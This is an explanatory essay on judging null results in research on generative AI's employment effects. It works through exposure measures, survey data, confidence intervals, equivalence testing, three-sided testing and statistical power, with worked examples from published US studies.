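# When a null result on AI job effects is strong evidence of no effect

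## What studies of AI and jobs measure, and three ways to get a null

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to measure how generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, affects employment. In most studies, they rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, or already does, and then check whether jobs or unemployment have changed differently in high-ranked occupations than in low-ranked ones. In the United States, most of these comparisons have found no clear fall in employment, as Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* An estimate that a statistical test cannot distinguish from zero is called a null result.

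A study may find no effect of AI on jobs because there is none, because it had too little data, or because something else in the economy hid the effect. A null result is informative when its margin of error excludes every effect large enough to matter and the study's design would have detected such an effect. Judging that requires knowing how researchers score occupations, where their job counts come from and how they turn those counts into an estimate.

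### Scoring occupations

An exposure measure scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, used five such measures that differ a good deal in how they were built.

The measure these studies relied on most comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans. They asked about 2,000 online gig workers how closely each common application of AI relates to each ability that jobs call for, then weighted the answers by how much each occupation needs each ability and added them up. Genetic counselors and financial examiners score near the top, and dancers and construction helpers score near the bottom. Eloundou and colleagues scored individual tasks. A task counts fully if a language model alone would halve the time it takes, and counts half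 if the saving needs extra software or an image generator. An occupation with ten tasks, three that count fully and four that count half, scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Webb compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of job descriptions.

Newer measures use records of what people do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, start from the tasks that a language model could do. They give full weight to tasks that users hand over to Claude and half weight to tasks that users work on alongside it.

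These scores differ. Clerical and office jobs rank high on potential exposure and low on current use, as Jed Kolko notes in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Most of the scores also don't distinguish between AI replacing a worker and AI making the worker faster and more valuable.

### Where the job counts come from

Four kinds of data supply nearly all the evidence.

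| Data | What it records | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Interviews with roughly 60,000 US households: who works, in which occupation, who is looking for work | Monthly |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Jobs and wages in each detailed occupation, from a US survey of employers | Yearly, for May |
| ADP payroll records | Individual workers' jobs and pay at firms that buy payroll services from ADP | Monthly |
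| National registers, as in Denmark | Government records of every job and employer | Monthly or yearly, by country |

The CPS is public, is published quickly and includes people without work, so most US null results come from it. Interviewers return to the same household a year later, so researchers can follow individuals. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, does this for workers aged 55 and over. However, the CPS has no figures for October 2025. It classifies unemployed people by their last job, so people who have never had a job drop out of any comparison by AI exposure. Splitting its 60,000 households by occupation and then by age also leaves very few people in some groups.

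The OEWS survey reaches far more workplaces and gives finer occupational detail, but it doesn't cover unemployed people. It is also slow to show changes because each May estimate pools six half-yearly rounds of responses, so the May 2025 figures still draw on responses from late 2022.

ADP's records cover millions of workers, enough to follow narrow groups such as 22-to-25-year-olds in one occupation. But they cover only ADP's clients, and researchers need a data agreement to use them. Registers cover almost everyone. According to *What is really happening to jobs?* from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), researchers in Denmark have linked registers to surveys of how workers use AI and have so far found no effect on employment, hours or earnings.

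### From a sample to an interval

A survey reaches only some people or firms, and a different sample would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. Adding and subtracting about 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value, provided the study had no systematic error. An estimate is statistically significant, at the usual 5% level, when its interval excludes zero.

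For example, Meng and Chen used OEWS data on 686 occupations to relate job growth between May 2022 and May 2025 to observed AI use, holding wages and broad occupational group constant. An occupation one standard deviation higher on AI use, roughly the typical distance from the average, grew about 0.7% less over the three years. The standard error was 0.76 points. Since 1.96 × 0.76 is about 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2% to +0.8%. The result is a null because the interval contains zero, but the interval also contains a loss of 2%.

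### Difference-in-differences

Knowing that employment in exposed occupations rose or fell is not much use alone, because the whole economy moves. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. It takes four numbers, invented here:

| Jobs, in thousands | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 200 | 204 | +2% |
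| Comparison occupations | 100 | 105 | +5% |

The estimate is 2 − 5 = −3 percentage points. Exposed occupations added jobs but ended about 3% smaller than if they had grown as fast as the others.

Attributing the gap in growth between exposed and less exposed occupations to AI assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. If rising interest rates would have held the exposed occupations to 3% growth anyway, AI accounts for only one point of the three-point gap. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because nobody can observe the years since 2022 without AI.

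Researchers look for indirect evidence with an event study, which repeats the same calculation for every month or quarter relative to a reference date just before the change. Estimates for earlier dates should be close to zero, and later ones show how the effect builds. This is difficult with AI because it has no clear start date. Studies usually use ChatGPT's release, but few workplaces changed that winter. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, chose not to set a start date because they thought 2026 might be the first year with enough workplace use to detect an effect. They compared recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 with that of older graduates and of young people without degrees, and found no significant relative rise.

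### What the main US nulls found

The best-known null comes from the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, which tracks AI's effects on the labor market using the CPS. Its first release covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and compared changes in the mix of occupations with those that followed the arrival of commercial computers and the internet. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers reported that the mix had changed slightly faster than in those earlier periods, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had stayed steady, and the unemployed were not increasingly people from exposed occupations. The researchers acknowledged that their method might miss small effects that were just beginning.

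Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reported that an update in early 2026 gave much the same picture and also found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. In May 2026 the lab published a more formal estimate using synthetic difference-in-differences. This method weights the less exposed occupations so that together they track the exposed ones before AI arrived, then compares the two groups afterwards. Meng and Chen give the estimate's 95% interval for the first quarter of 2026 as about ±0.008 percentage points.

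The interval is less tight than it sounds, because its unit is an average occupation's share of all employment. If 350 occupations split employment evenly, each would hold about 0.29% of it, and 0.008 points would be nearly 3% of its jobs. Meng and Chen lacked the baseline shares for an exact conversion, but by their rough one, the lower end of the interval is about the same as in their own CPS version of the comparison, a relative loss of 5%. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

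Eckhardt and Goldschlag also used the CPS but looked mainly at unemployment. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure. Between 2022 and early 2025 the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. They then looked for displaced workers elsewhere. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or changing occupation more than before, and industries that employ many of them kept growing.

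Switching exposure measures changed the results little, with two exceptions. Unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to everyone else by about 0.2 percentage points on Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4-scored measure and about 0.3 points on a measure by Eisfeldt and colleagues. Eckhardt and Goldschlag consider these differences very small and warn that they need not reflect AI at all. They judged most of their evidence by eye from lines on charts, and they give no confidence interval for the gap between 0.30 and 0.94, so their main result is hard to use as a bound on the size of any effect.

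SIEPR reran their code on data into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed group and 0.85 for the least. The most exposed group's rate has still risen no faster than the least exposed group's, but the difference between the two increases has shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. If both analyses measure from the same starting point, the most exposed group's unemployment rate rose by almost half a point in about a year, while the least exposed group's barely changed.

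Chandar, an economist at Stanford, also found little change when he studied employment in exposed jobs with the CPS. In his 2025 overview, *AI and Labor Markets*, he interprets his study and several others using the same survey as showing small changes at most. He adds that he had been much less sure about young workers, because the CPS has so few of them in any one occupation. Meng and Chen re-estimated a simplified version of his comparison between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, from late 2022 to early 2025. Employment grew about 0.6% more in the most exposed quarter, with an interval from −4.9% to +6.3%. For the Budget Lab's comparison, from early 2022 to early 2026, they estimated a difference of +1.3%, with an interval from −5.0% to +7.6%. They built these intervals by randomly reweighting whole groups of occupations nearly two million times, to account for shocks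 that affect everyone in an occupation, such as bookkeeping, at once.

Some studies do find effects. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. The rise came from slower job finding, as exposed workers were not losing jobs any faster. This is hard to reconcile with the Budget Lab's finding that unemployment durations held steady, although Kaymak had most of another year of data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement in ADP's records but a widening gap for workers aged 22 to 25.

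### Three readings of a null

A study may find no significant relation between AI exposure and employment for three reasons. AI may have had no effect worth noticing. It may have had an effect that the study was too imprecise to detect. Or a bias of roughly equal size in the opposite direction may have cancelled the effect in the estimate.

A result described as "not significant" could be either of the first two kinds of null. Suppose two studies of job growth in exposed occupations both estimate that AI raised employment by 0.1%.

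| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | +0.1% | 0.5 | −0.9% to +1.1% |
| Study B | +0.1% | 4.0 | −7.7% to +7.9% |

Both intervals contain zero, and both studies would get the same headline. If we are worried about a 5% loss of jobs, Study A comfortably rules it out. Study B is compatible with that loss, with a 7% loss, and with a large gain. The p-value, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero, is about 0.84 for Study A and 0.98 for Study B. Anyone who took a higher p-value as stronger evidence of no effect would pick the wrong study. Meng and Chen's versions of the Budget Lab and Chandar comparisons are much more like Study B, with intervals that each span more than ten points.

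A narrow confidence interval does not rule out bias, because the standard error only measures random variation. Suppose AI cuts employment in exposed occupations by 3% while a construction slump cuts it by 3% in the comparison group. The estimated effect would be zero, and a bigger sample would only narrow the interval around zero. Exposed and unexposed workers also differ in other ways that could bias the estimate. Exposed workers are better educated and better paid, and 70% of the least exposed group in Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data are men. Kolko lists pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant labor as other possible differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. Some of these would hide a job loss from AI, while others, such as over-hiring in technology, would create the appearance of one.

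A reasonable objection is that a bias would cancel a real effect only by coincidence. It would need the right sign and about the right size, and it would have to keep growing in step with the effect as AI use spreads. That is a fair reason to give some weight to the Budget Lab's run of similar results, but two things weaken it. Successive releases share most of their data, so they are far from independent tests. And when an interval is ten points wide, even partial cancellation can produce a null. A 4% loss from AI and a 2% gain from something else would leave an estimate of −2%, and an interval that wide would still include zero.

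## Equivalence tests: showing that an effect is too small to matter

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that AI has had no effect on jobs and reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising were it true. This standard is demanding for showing that AI has reduced employment but far too easy for showing that it has had no effect, because researchers start by assuming that conclusion and keep it unless the data give them enough reason to reject it. Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* that less precise estimates are more likely to produce a null result.

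An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that an effect is too small to matter. They first state an equivalence margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and their data must be strong enough to reject that assumption. With a margin of 5%, the invented Study A would pass easily, but Study B, with its standard error of 4 points, could not pass even if its estimate were zero.

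### Two one-sided tests

Most researchers run an equivalence test as two one-sided tests, a procedure that Schuirmann put into its modern form in 1987. Call the estimate b, its standard error s and the margin M. The hypothesis to reject is that the true effect is −M or lower, or M or higher. Each half gets its own test:

- Lower test: (b + M)/s must be at least 1.645.
- Upper test: (b − M)/s must be at most −1.645.

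The lower test rules out a large negative effect, and the upper test rules out a large positive one. An estimate passes only if both succeed. The number 1.645 is the point that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail.

Multiplying through by s and rearranging gives b − 1.645s ≥ −M and b + 1.645s ≤ M. The left-hand sides are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, so the procedure is equivalent to checking that this interval lies inside the margins.

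A 90% interval gives a test with a 5% error rate, and the two tests need no correction, because the true effect cannot be both above M and below −M. If it is above M, a false claim of equivalence requires the upper test to pass by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the lower test as well can only make the mistake rarer.

Some authors prefer a stricter rule. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, a note on null results in finance, compares the margin with the ends of the 95% interval instead of the 90% interval. The two rules can disagree in close cases. In Meng and Chen's regression on employer survey data, the 95% interval reaches down to −2.2% and the 90% interval to about −1.9%. With a margin of 2%, the result would pass the equivalence test but fail Tan's rule.

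Often only one of the two tests is needed. Someone who claims that AI has not cut employment needs only the lower test, because a large gain would not contradict the claim. Tan notes that a single "no effect" statement is often used when the data rule out harm but not benefit, or the reverse. For example, Meng and Chen's version of Chandar's employment comparison has a 95% interval from −4.9% to +6.3%. With a 5% margin, this narrowly rules out a relative loss as large as the margin but not a relative gain of that size.

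### A worked example: the unemployment gap

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among unexposed workers. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with CPS data for November 2022 to January 2026 and found a null result. They estimated the change in the gap at 0.21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.58.

The 95% interval is 0.73 points wide, which is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.73/3.92 = 0.186. The 90% interval is then 0.21 ± 1.645 × 0.186, or about −0.10 to 0.52. Here are both tests at two possible margins.

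| Margin (points) | Lower test (needs 1.645 or more) | Upper test (needs −1.645 or less) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.5 | −4.2 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | −1.56 | Narrowly fails |

The data comfortably rule out a one-point rise in the gap, but they do not quite rule out a half-point rise. If the true effect were half a point, an estimate as low as 0.21 would occur about 6% of the time, which is slightly too often to dismiss that effect. The best single guess is still 0.21, so this result does not mean that AI widened the gap by half a point.

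This calculation assumes that estimates would follow a normal distribution if researchers repeated the survey many times. That seems reasonable here because the published interval is nearly symmetric around the estimate. With few observations or few groups of workers, researchers replace 1.645 with a slightly larger number from Student's t-distribution, such as 1.66 for 100 degrees of freedom. A bigger worry is that Meng and Chen built this interval from only 499 random reweightings of the data. Another run could move the ends of the interval by a hundredth of a point or two, and the estimate misses the half-point margin by about that much.

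The test also accounts only for sampling error. Meng and Chen ran the same comparison for November 2015 to January 2019, before generative AI could have affected anyone's job, and the gap widened by 0.31 points, more than it did after ChatGPT. The interval around that estimate also contains zero. But if the gap can drift by a few tenths of a point for unrelated reasons, a drift in the opposite direction after ChatGPT could have hidden a real effect of similar size.

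A half-point rise in unemployment may also reflect far more lost jobs than it seems to, because people do not stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen assume that one in four displaced workers becomes unemployed, and that 45% of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, either by finding a job or by giving up the search. On those assumptions, the extra unemployment at any time is only about 2.8% of all the workers displaced so far, so a half-point margin would allow for the displacement of 0.5/0.028, or about 18%, of the exposed group. The assumptions are rough, and a net loss that large would have shown up in the employment comparisons, whose intervals stop near −5%. Still, a small margin for unemployment can allow for a lot of displacement.

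### Three-sided testing

A failed equivalence test leaves a question open. The effect might be clearly large, or the study might be too noisy to tell. Three-sided testing, which Goeman, Solari and Stijnen developed in 2010, separates these cases. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, give a tutorial version with four possible conclusions:

| Where the interval lies | Conclusion |
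|---|---|
| 95% interval entirely below −M | Meaningful negative effect |
| 90% interval entirely between −M and M | Practically zero |
| 95% interval entirely above M | Meaningful positive effect |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The outer rows use the wider interval because a small true effect can be mistaken for a meaningfully negative one or a meaningfully positive one, and each mistake gets half of the 5% error allowance.

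Isager and Fitzgerald illustrate the procedure with a company testing a sales tactic, where a change of less than $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales does not matter. If the tactic clearly lowers sales by more than that, the company bans it. If it clearly raises sales by more than that, the company makes it compulsory. If the effect is clearly smaller than $10,000 either way, each branch can choose whether to use it, and if the result is inconclusive, the experiment continues. For the unemployment gap, the result is inconclusive at a margin of 0.5 points, but at a margin of 1 point the gap is practically zero.

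Three-sided testing differs most from common practice when samples are large. Many researchers test against zero first and run an equivalence test only if the result is not significant. Suppose a study of millions of payroll records found that AI raised unemployment by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.05. The result is highly significant, so these researchers would report an effect. But the 90% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, well inside a half-point margin. Under three-sided testing, the effect would count as too small to matter, even though it is almost certainly not zero.

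### How often published nulls pass

Fitzgerald checked how many of the null results that economists publish would pass an equivalence test. He searched the abstracts of articles from 2020 to 2023 in five leading economics journals and found 279 claims that some relationship was absent or negligible. More than 72% of the claims lacked a qualification such as "no significant effect" or "no evidence of an effect". Using public data, he was able to reproduce and standardize 876 estimates behind 135 of the claims, which came from 81 articles.

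To compare studies with different units, he expressed each estimate both in standard deviations of the outcome and as a partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables move together with others held fixed. He set the margins at 0.2 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.1, both conventional benchmarks for a "small" effect. These margins are generous, because more than a quarter of all published estimates in economics are smaller than a correlation of 0.1.

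For the average claim, 36% to 39% of the supporting estimates failed the test when effects were measured in standard deviations, depending on how Fitzgerald weighted claims and articles. When effects were measured as correlations, 61% to 63% failed. Large estimates explained some of the failures, but imprecision explained more. Fitzgerald's first version, from earlier in 2024, put the lowest figure at 37%, and the 2025 version of *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* keeps the range of 36% to 63%.

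He also surveyed 62 researchers on a platform that collects predictions of study results. The median respondent would have accepted a failure rate of about 11% for the standard-deviation margin and 13% for the correlation margin, but expected 35% and 38%. The prediction was about right for the standard-deviation margin and too low for the correlation margin. To bring the correlation failure rate down to the acceptable 13%, Fitzgerald had to widen the margin to 0.317, which would mean calling nearly three-quarters of published effects in economics practically zero.

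The failure rates alone don't establish Fitzgerald's conclusion that many of these null claims are probably false negatives, meaning real effects that the researchers missed. An estimate that fails an equivalence test is compatible with an effect above the margin and usually also with no effect at all. He also uses the same margins for every topic, which he accepts is wrong for judging any single study. A safer conclusion is that a refereed claim of "no effect" in a leading journal often means only that the researchers could not tell whether there was one. Studies of AI and jobs mostly come out as working papers and policy briefs, and I see no reason to expect their nulls to be more precise.

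### When a nonsignificant result is informative

Fitzgerald's figures might suggest that a nonsignificant result usually teaches us little. Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, argues that it often teaches more than a significant one. He imagines a reader who has some belief about the size of an effect and then learns only whether a study found a significant result. Before the study, the reader's belief must be an average of what they would believe after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The less likely outcome therefore has to move them further. Abadie shows that the ratio is simple:

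(change in belief after a null) / (change in belief after a significant result) = P(significant) / P(null)

A null is thus more informative than a significant result whenever the reader thought beforehand that a significant result had more than a 50% chance. Abadie estimated that chance at 0.563, using 18 laboratory experiments in economics that other teams had repeated. At that value, a null is about 29% more informative than a significant result (0.563/0.437 ≈ 1.29). He cautions that 0.563 may be too high because the experiments were all published and journals favor significant results.

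How much a null result on AI and jobs should change a reader's view depends on what the reader expected and how good the study was. Someone who thought AI was destroying office work, and that a study had a 90% chance of detecting this, should change their view nine times as much after a null result as after a significant one. A null result should barely change the view of someone who expected a tiny effect and gave the study a 10% chance of finding anything.

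Abadie's and Fitzgerald's results are compatible because Abadie measures how far beliefs should move, while an equivalence test checks whether the data exclude an effect of a particular size. A result with a wide interval can change beliefs without excluding that effect. The interval in Meng and Chen's version of the Budget Lab comparison reaches down to −5%. Someone who expected AI to have removed 20% of exposed jobs by early 2026 should change their mind, but someone worried about a 3% loss has learned little. Abadie also shows that statistical significance adds no information once readers know the estimate and its standard error, so he recommends confidence intervals.

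### Who sets the margin, and when

To show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one, drug companies must fix the margin before the trial. International guidelines from 1998 and 2000 require them to justify it with "both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement", according to *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026). Research on AI and jobs has no such regulator, so researchers have to get a margin from another source.

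One way to choose the margin is to base it on the decision at stake. Tan defines the margin as the smallest effect that would change what someone does, and wants researchers to state it in real units and for a named difference in exposure. A margin of "two percent" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares the top and bottom quarters of occupations or two occupations one standard deviation apart. Numbers of people may help more than percentages. In a group of 40 million workers, half a percentage point of unemployment is 200,000 people. A ministry deciding whether to expand retraining might well care about that, but a central bank might not.

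Forecasts can also supply the margin. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A study can test whether losses are on course for that. But the margin would be very wide, so passing the test would be evidence against the forecast and little evidence against a loss of 5%. Most forecasts also give an end date but no timeline for the losses before it. If the losses arrive late, an early null is compatible with the forecast being right.

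The margin can be based on an earlier shock. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Anthropic's researchers say their data should reveal a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, a white-collar version of the Great Recession. For a group with 3% unemployment, doubling adds three points, and the CPS estimate of 0.21 easily rules that out. But most people would think some smaller increases matter. Meng and Chen base their margin on AI use instead. Their full-conversion benchmark is the fall in employment expected if all the time workers report saving with AI translated into fewer jobs.

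The one-point margin in the worked example has a weaker basis, because it is roughly the smallest rise that Anthropic's researchers say their design could detect. The margin has to come from outside the study. Otherwise, a noisier study, which can detect only larger effects, would get a wider margin and pass the test more easily.

Fitzgerald suggests setting the margin by asking people with no stake in the result for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The median answer would become the margin. Researchers already use prediction platforms to ask experts what effect they expect, so adding this question would take little extra work. For AI and jobs, the survey could cover unions, employers and labor ministries as well as economists.

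When the margin is chosen matters as much as where it comes from. A researcher who has seen that the 90% interval for the unemployment gap ends at 0.52 can set a margin of 0.6 to claim equivalence, or 0.5 to keep the question open. If researchers always set the margin just beyond the interval, they will claim equivalence every time, whatever the true effect, and the 5% error rate will no longer hold. Fitzgerald calls this "ROPE-hacking", after the "region of practical equivalence" between the margins, and cites strong evidence of it in medical research. Announcing the margin in advance only partly solves the problem, because a researcher can still choose one that is too wide.

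For AI, this means treating margins that appear alongside the results with some suspicion, including the 0.5 and 1 in the worked example. Meng and Chen are unusually open in listing the analysis choices they made after they knew the results, including which occupations to count.

### Are margins arbitrary?

Critics of equivalence tests say that the choice of margin is a matter of opinion, so the conclusion is too. Two economists could reach opposite conclusions from the same 0.21 points if one used a margin of 0.5 and the other a margin of 1.

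Tan replies that the usual practice has a margin too, and a worse one. Anyone who reads a nonsignificant result as "no effect" is treating every value in the confidence interval as too small to matter. The margin is then wherever the interval ends, so a noisier study has a wider one. Tan admits that he read the insignificant coefficients in his own doctoral thesis this way for sixteen years. If researchers state the margin, others can at least dispute it.

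Koobs and Koning go further and suggest that researchers drop the fixed margin and report the smallest margin the data support. For the unemployment gap, that is about 0.52 points, the upper end of the 90% interval. Readers can then compare it with whatever effect size they consider important. The number is also useful to someone who has no margin in mind. Suppose the harm from a policy mistake grows with the true effect on unemployment. An official who plans for 0.52 points will underestimate that harm no more than 5% of the time, if the estimate is unbiased.

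Earlier statisticians objected that this is not a proper test. Campbell and Gustafson observed that when the margin is derived from the data, the same data will always reject an effect that large, so the rejection proves nothing. Ng calculated that an identical new study would reject an effect that large only half the time. Koobs and Koning accept both points but think they miss the purpose, because a decision-maker needs a reliable upper bound more than a yes-or-no answer.

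They do warn against choosing the confidence level afterwards. A researcher who calculates the bound at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence and then reports the most convenient one loses the guarantee. They propose replacing ordinary tests with e-values, a newer measure of evidence. E-values give a bound for each confidence level, and readers can freely choose among them, with a guarantee that holds on average over the choices.

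Most readers need only an ordinary confidence interval to apply their own margin, provided the paper reports that interval. Eckhardt and Goldschlag report no interval for their main comparison, so readers would have to go back to the data to check it against any margin.

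## Statistical power: the smallest effect a study could have seen

A confidence interval shows which effects a finished study excludes. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Suppose AI had cut employment in exposed occupations by 5%, and a study had 30% power to detect a loss of that size. The study would have a 70% chance of missing the loss, so a null result would be likely whether or not the loss had occurred.

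### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, estimates would scatter evenly around that threshold, and only half would be significant. For 80% of them to clear it, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 20% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below its center. So:

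minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The multiplier is slightly larger in small samples. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from MDRC, a US organization that evaluates social programs, puts it at 2.83.

The CPS unemployment gap has a standard error of about 0.186 percentage points, so its minimum detectable effect is about 0.52 points. This matches the upper end of the 90% interval from the previous section only by coincidence, because the minimum detectable effect depends on the standard error alone, while the end of the interval also depends on the estimate.

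Power falls quickly below half a point:

| True rise in the unemployment gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8% |
| 0.2 points | 19% |
| 0.3 points | 36% |
| 0.5 points | 77% |
| 1.0 points | over 99.9% |

If AI had widened the gap by 0.3 points, this comparison would still have come out null almost two-thirds of the time. The null result is therefore compatible with Kaymak's finding that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, as long as the difference is small.

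The CPS employment comparisons are much less sensitive. The intervals that Meng and Chen report imply standard errors of about 2.9 points for their version of Chandar's comparison and 3.2 points for the Budget Lab's, so the minimum detectable effects are relative losses of about 8% and 9%. If exposed occupations had lost 5% of their jobs relative to the others, the two comparisons would have produced a significant result only 42% and 34% of the time.

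Their regression on employer survey data can detect smaller effects. Its standard error of 0.76 gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.1% for occupations one standard deviation apart in AI use. Chandar's top and bottom quarters are further apart than that. If the effect grows in proportion to use, the minimum detectable effect between those quarters is about 3.7%, less than half the 8% for the CPS version.

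### Anthropic's unemployment comparison

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) is one of the few studies in this field to report the smallest effect its design could detect. It uses the usage-based score from the first section, called observed exposure. The score includes only tasks that a model could speed up and that people already use Claude for often enough at work, and it gives more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day. Computer programmers score highest, with 75% of their work covered, while cooks, bartenders and lifeguards score zero.

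By Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, a language model could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude's observed coverage of those occupations is 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with that among the 30% with no exposure. Just before ChatGPT's release, the exposed group earned 47% more and was almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree. Unemployment rose much more among the unexposed during the pandemic, but since then the two rates have moved similarly. After ChatGPT's release, the gap widened slightly on average, but the change was not statistically significant. They also tried other cutoffs for the exposed group, from the top half of workers to the top 5%, looked at 22-to-25-year-olds separately, and replaced the survey with unemployment insurance claims. None of these checks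 showed a clear effect.

From their confidence interval, they estimated that the design could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point. They then set that against two scenarios:

- If the most exposed 10% of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment in the top quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%.
- In a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in the top quarter would double from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled from 5% to 10% between 2007 and 2009.

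A three-point rise in unemployment would be easy to detect, since it is about 16 times Meng and Chen's standard error and three times the detectable effect that Massenkoff and McCrory give. The null result is strong evidence that no rise near that size had happened by early 2026, unless unemployment rose just as much in the comparison group. It is much weaker evidence against a half-point rise.

Massenkoff and McCrory describe the one-point figure as a ballpark estimate. If they meant an effect detectable with 80% power, their standard error would be 1/2.8, or about 0.36. That is roughly twice the standard error Meng and Chen got when they repeated the comparison, and it would cut the chance of detecting a half-point rise from 77% to about 29%.

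McCrory has since updated the comparison with newer government data and reached the same conclusion, according to *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In July 2026 he still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026).

### A significant estimate below the minimum detectable effect

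The one significant result in Massenkoff and McCrory's main analysis is a fall in the hiring of young workers into the most exposed occupations. The CPS interviews the same people in successive months, so they could count workers aged 22 to 25 who reported a job they hadn't had the month before. In occupations with no exposure, about 2% of young workers started a job each month, and that rate held steady. Entry into the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024, dropping by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT, the fall was 14% compared with 2022. It was barely significant, and there was no such fall among workers over 25.

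A barely significant estimate is about 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the standard error here must be about 7 points and the minimum detectable effect about 20%. The study could still find a significant fall of 14% because, as MDRC explains, the minimum detectable effect refers to the true effect, while significance depends on the estimate. If the true fall were 20%, half of all estimates would be smaller than 20%, but most of those would still be larger than 14% and so significant. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is significant once it reaches about 70% of the minimum detectable effect.

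The 14% estimate still needs some caution. If the true fall were 10%, the study would find a significant fall only about 29% of the time, always with an estimate of 14% or more, so significant results from low-power designs tend to overstate the effect. Massenkoff and McCrory also ran several other comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would be significant by chance. They add that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school, and that surveys measure job changes poorly.

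However, Kaymak also found slower job finding, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a widening employment gap for the same age group in payroll data. These findings make the hiring result more credible than its p-value alone would, though I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 14%.

### Why occupations count for more than workers

The CPS interviews about 60,000 households, but exposure studies get less statistical power from this sample than they would from independent observations. They give every worker in an occupation the same score, and workers in one occupation also share much of what happens to their jobs. If a chain of call centers closes, many customer service representatives become unemployed at once, so the hundredth one in the sample adds little information beyond the first fifty.

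Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and an ordinary standard error, which treats every worker as independent, is too small when the data are clustered. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the correction for the simplest case, where all clusters are the same size:

true variance / ordinary variance = 1 + (M − 1)ρ

Here M is the number of workers in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two workers in the same cluster. The standard error grows by the square root of this ratio. Even a tiny ρ can matter a lot. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes an earlier analysis of CPS earnings data with 18,946 workers in 49 states, or about 387 per state. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but 1 + 386 × 0.032 is about 13.3, so the correct standard errors for anything measured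 by state were 3.7 times the ordinary ones. For that purpose, the sample was equivalent to about 1,400 independent workers.

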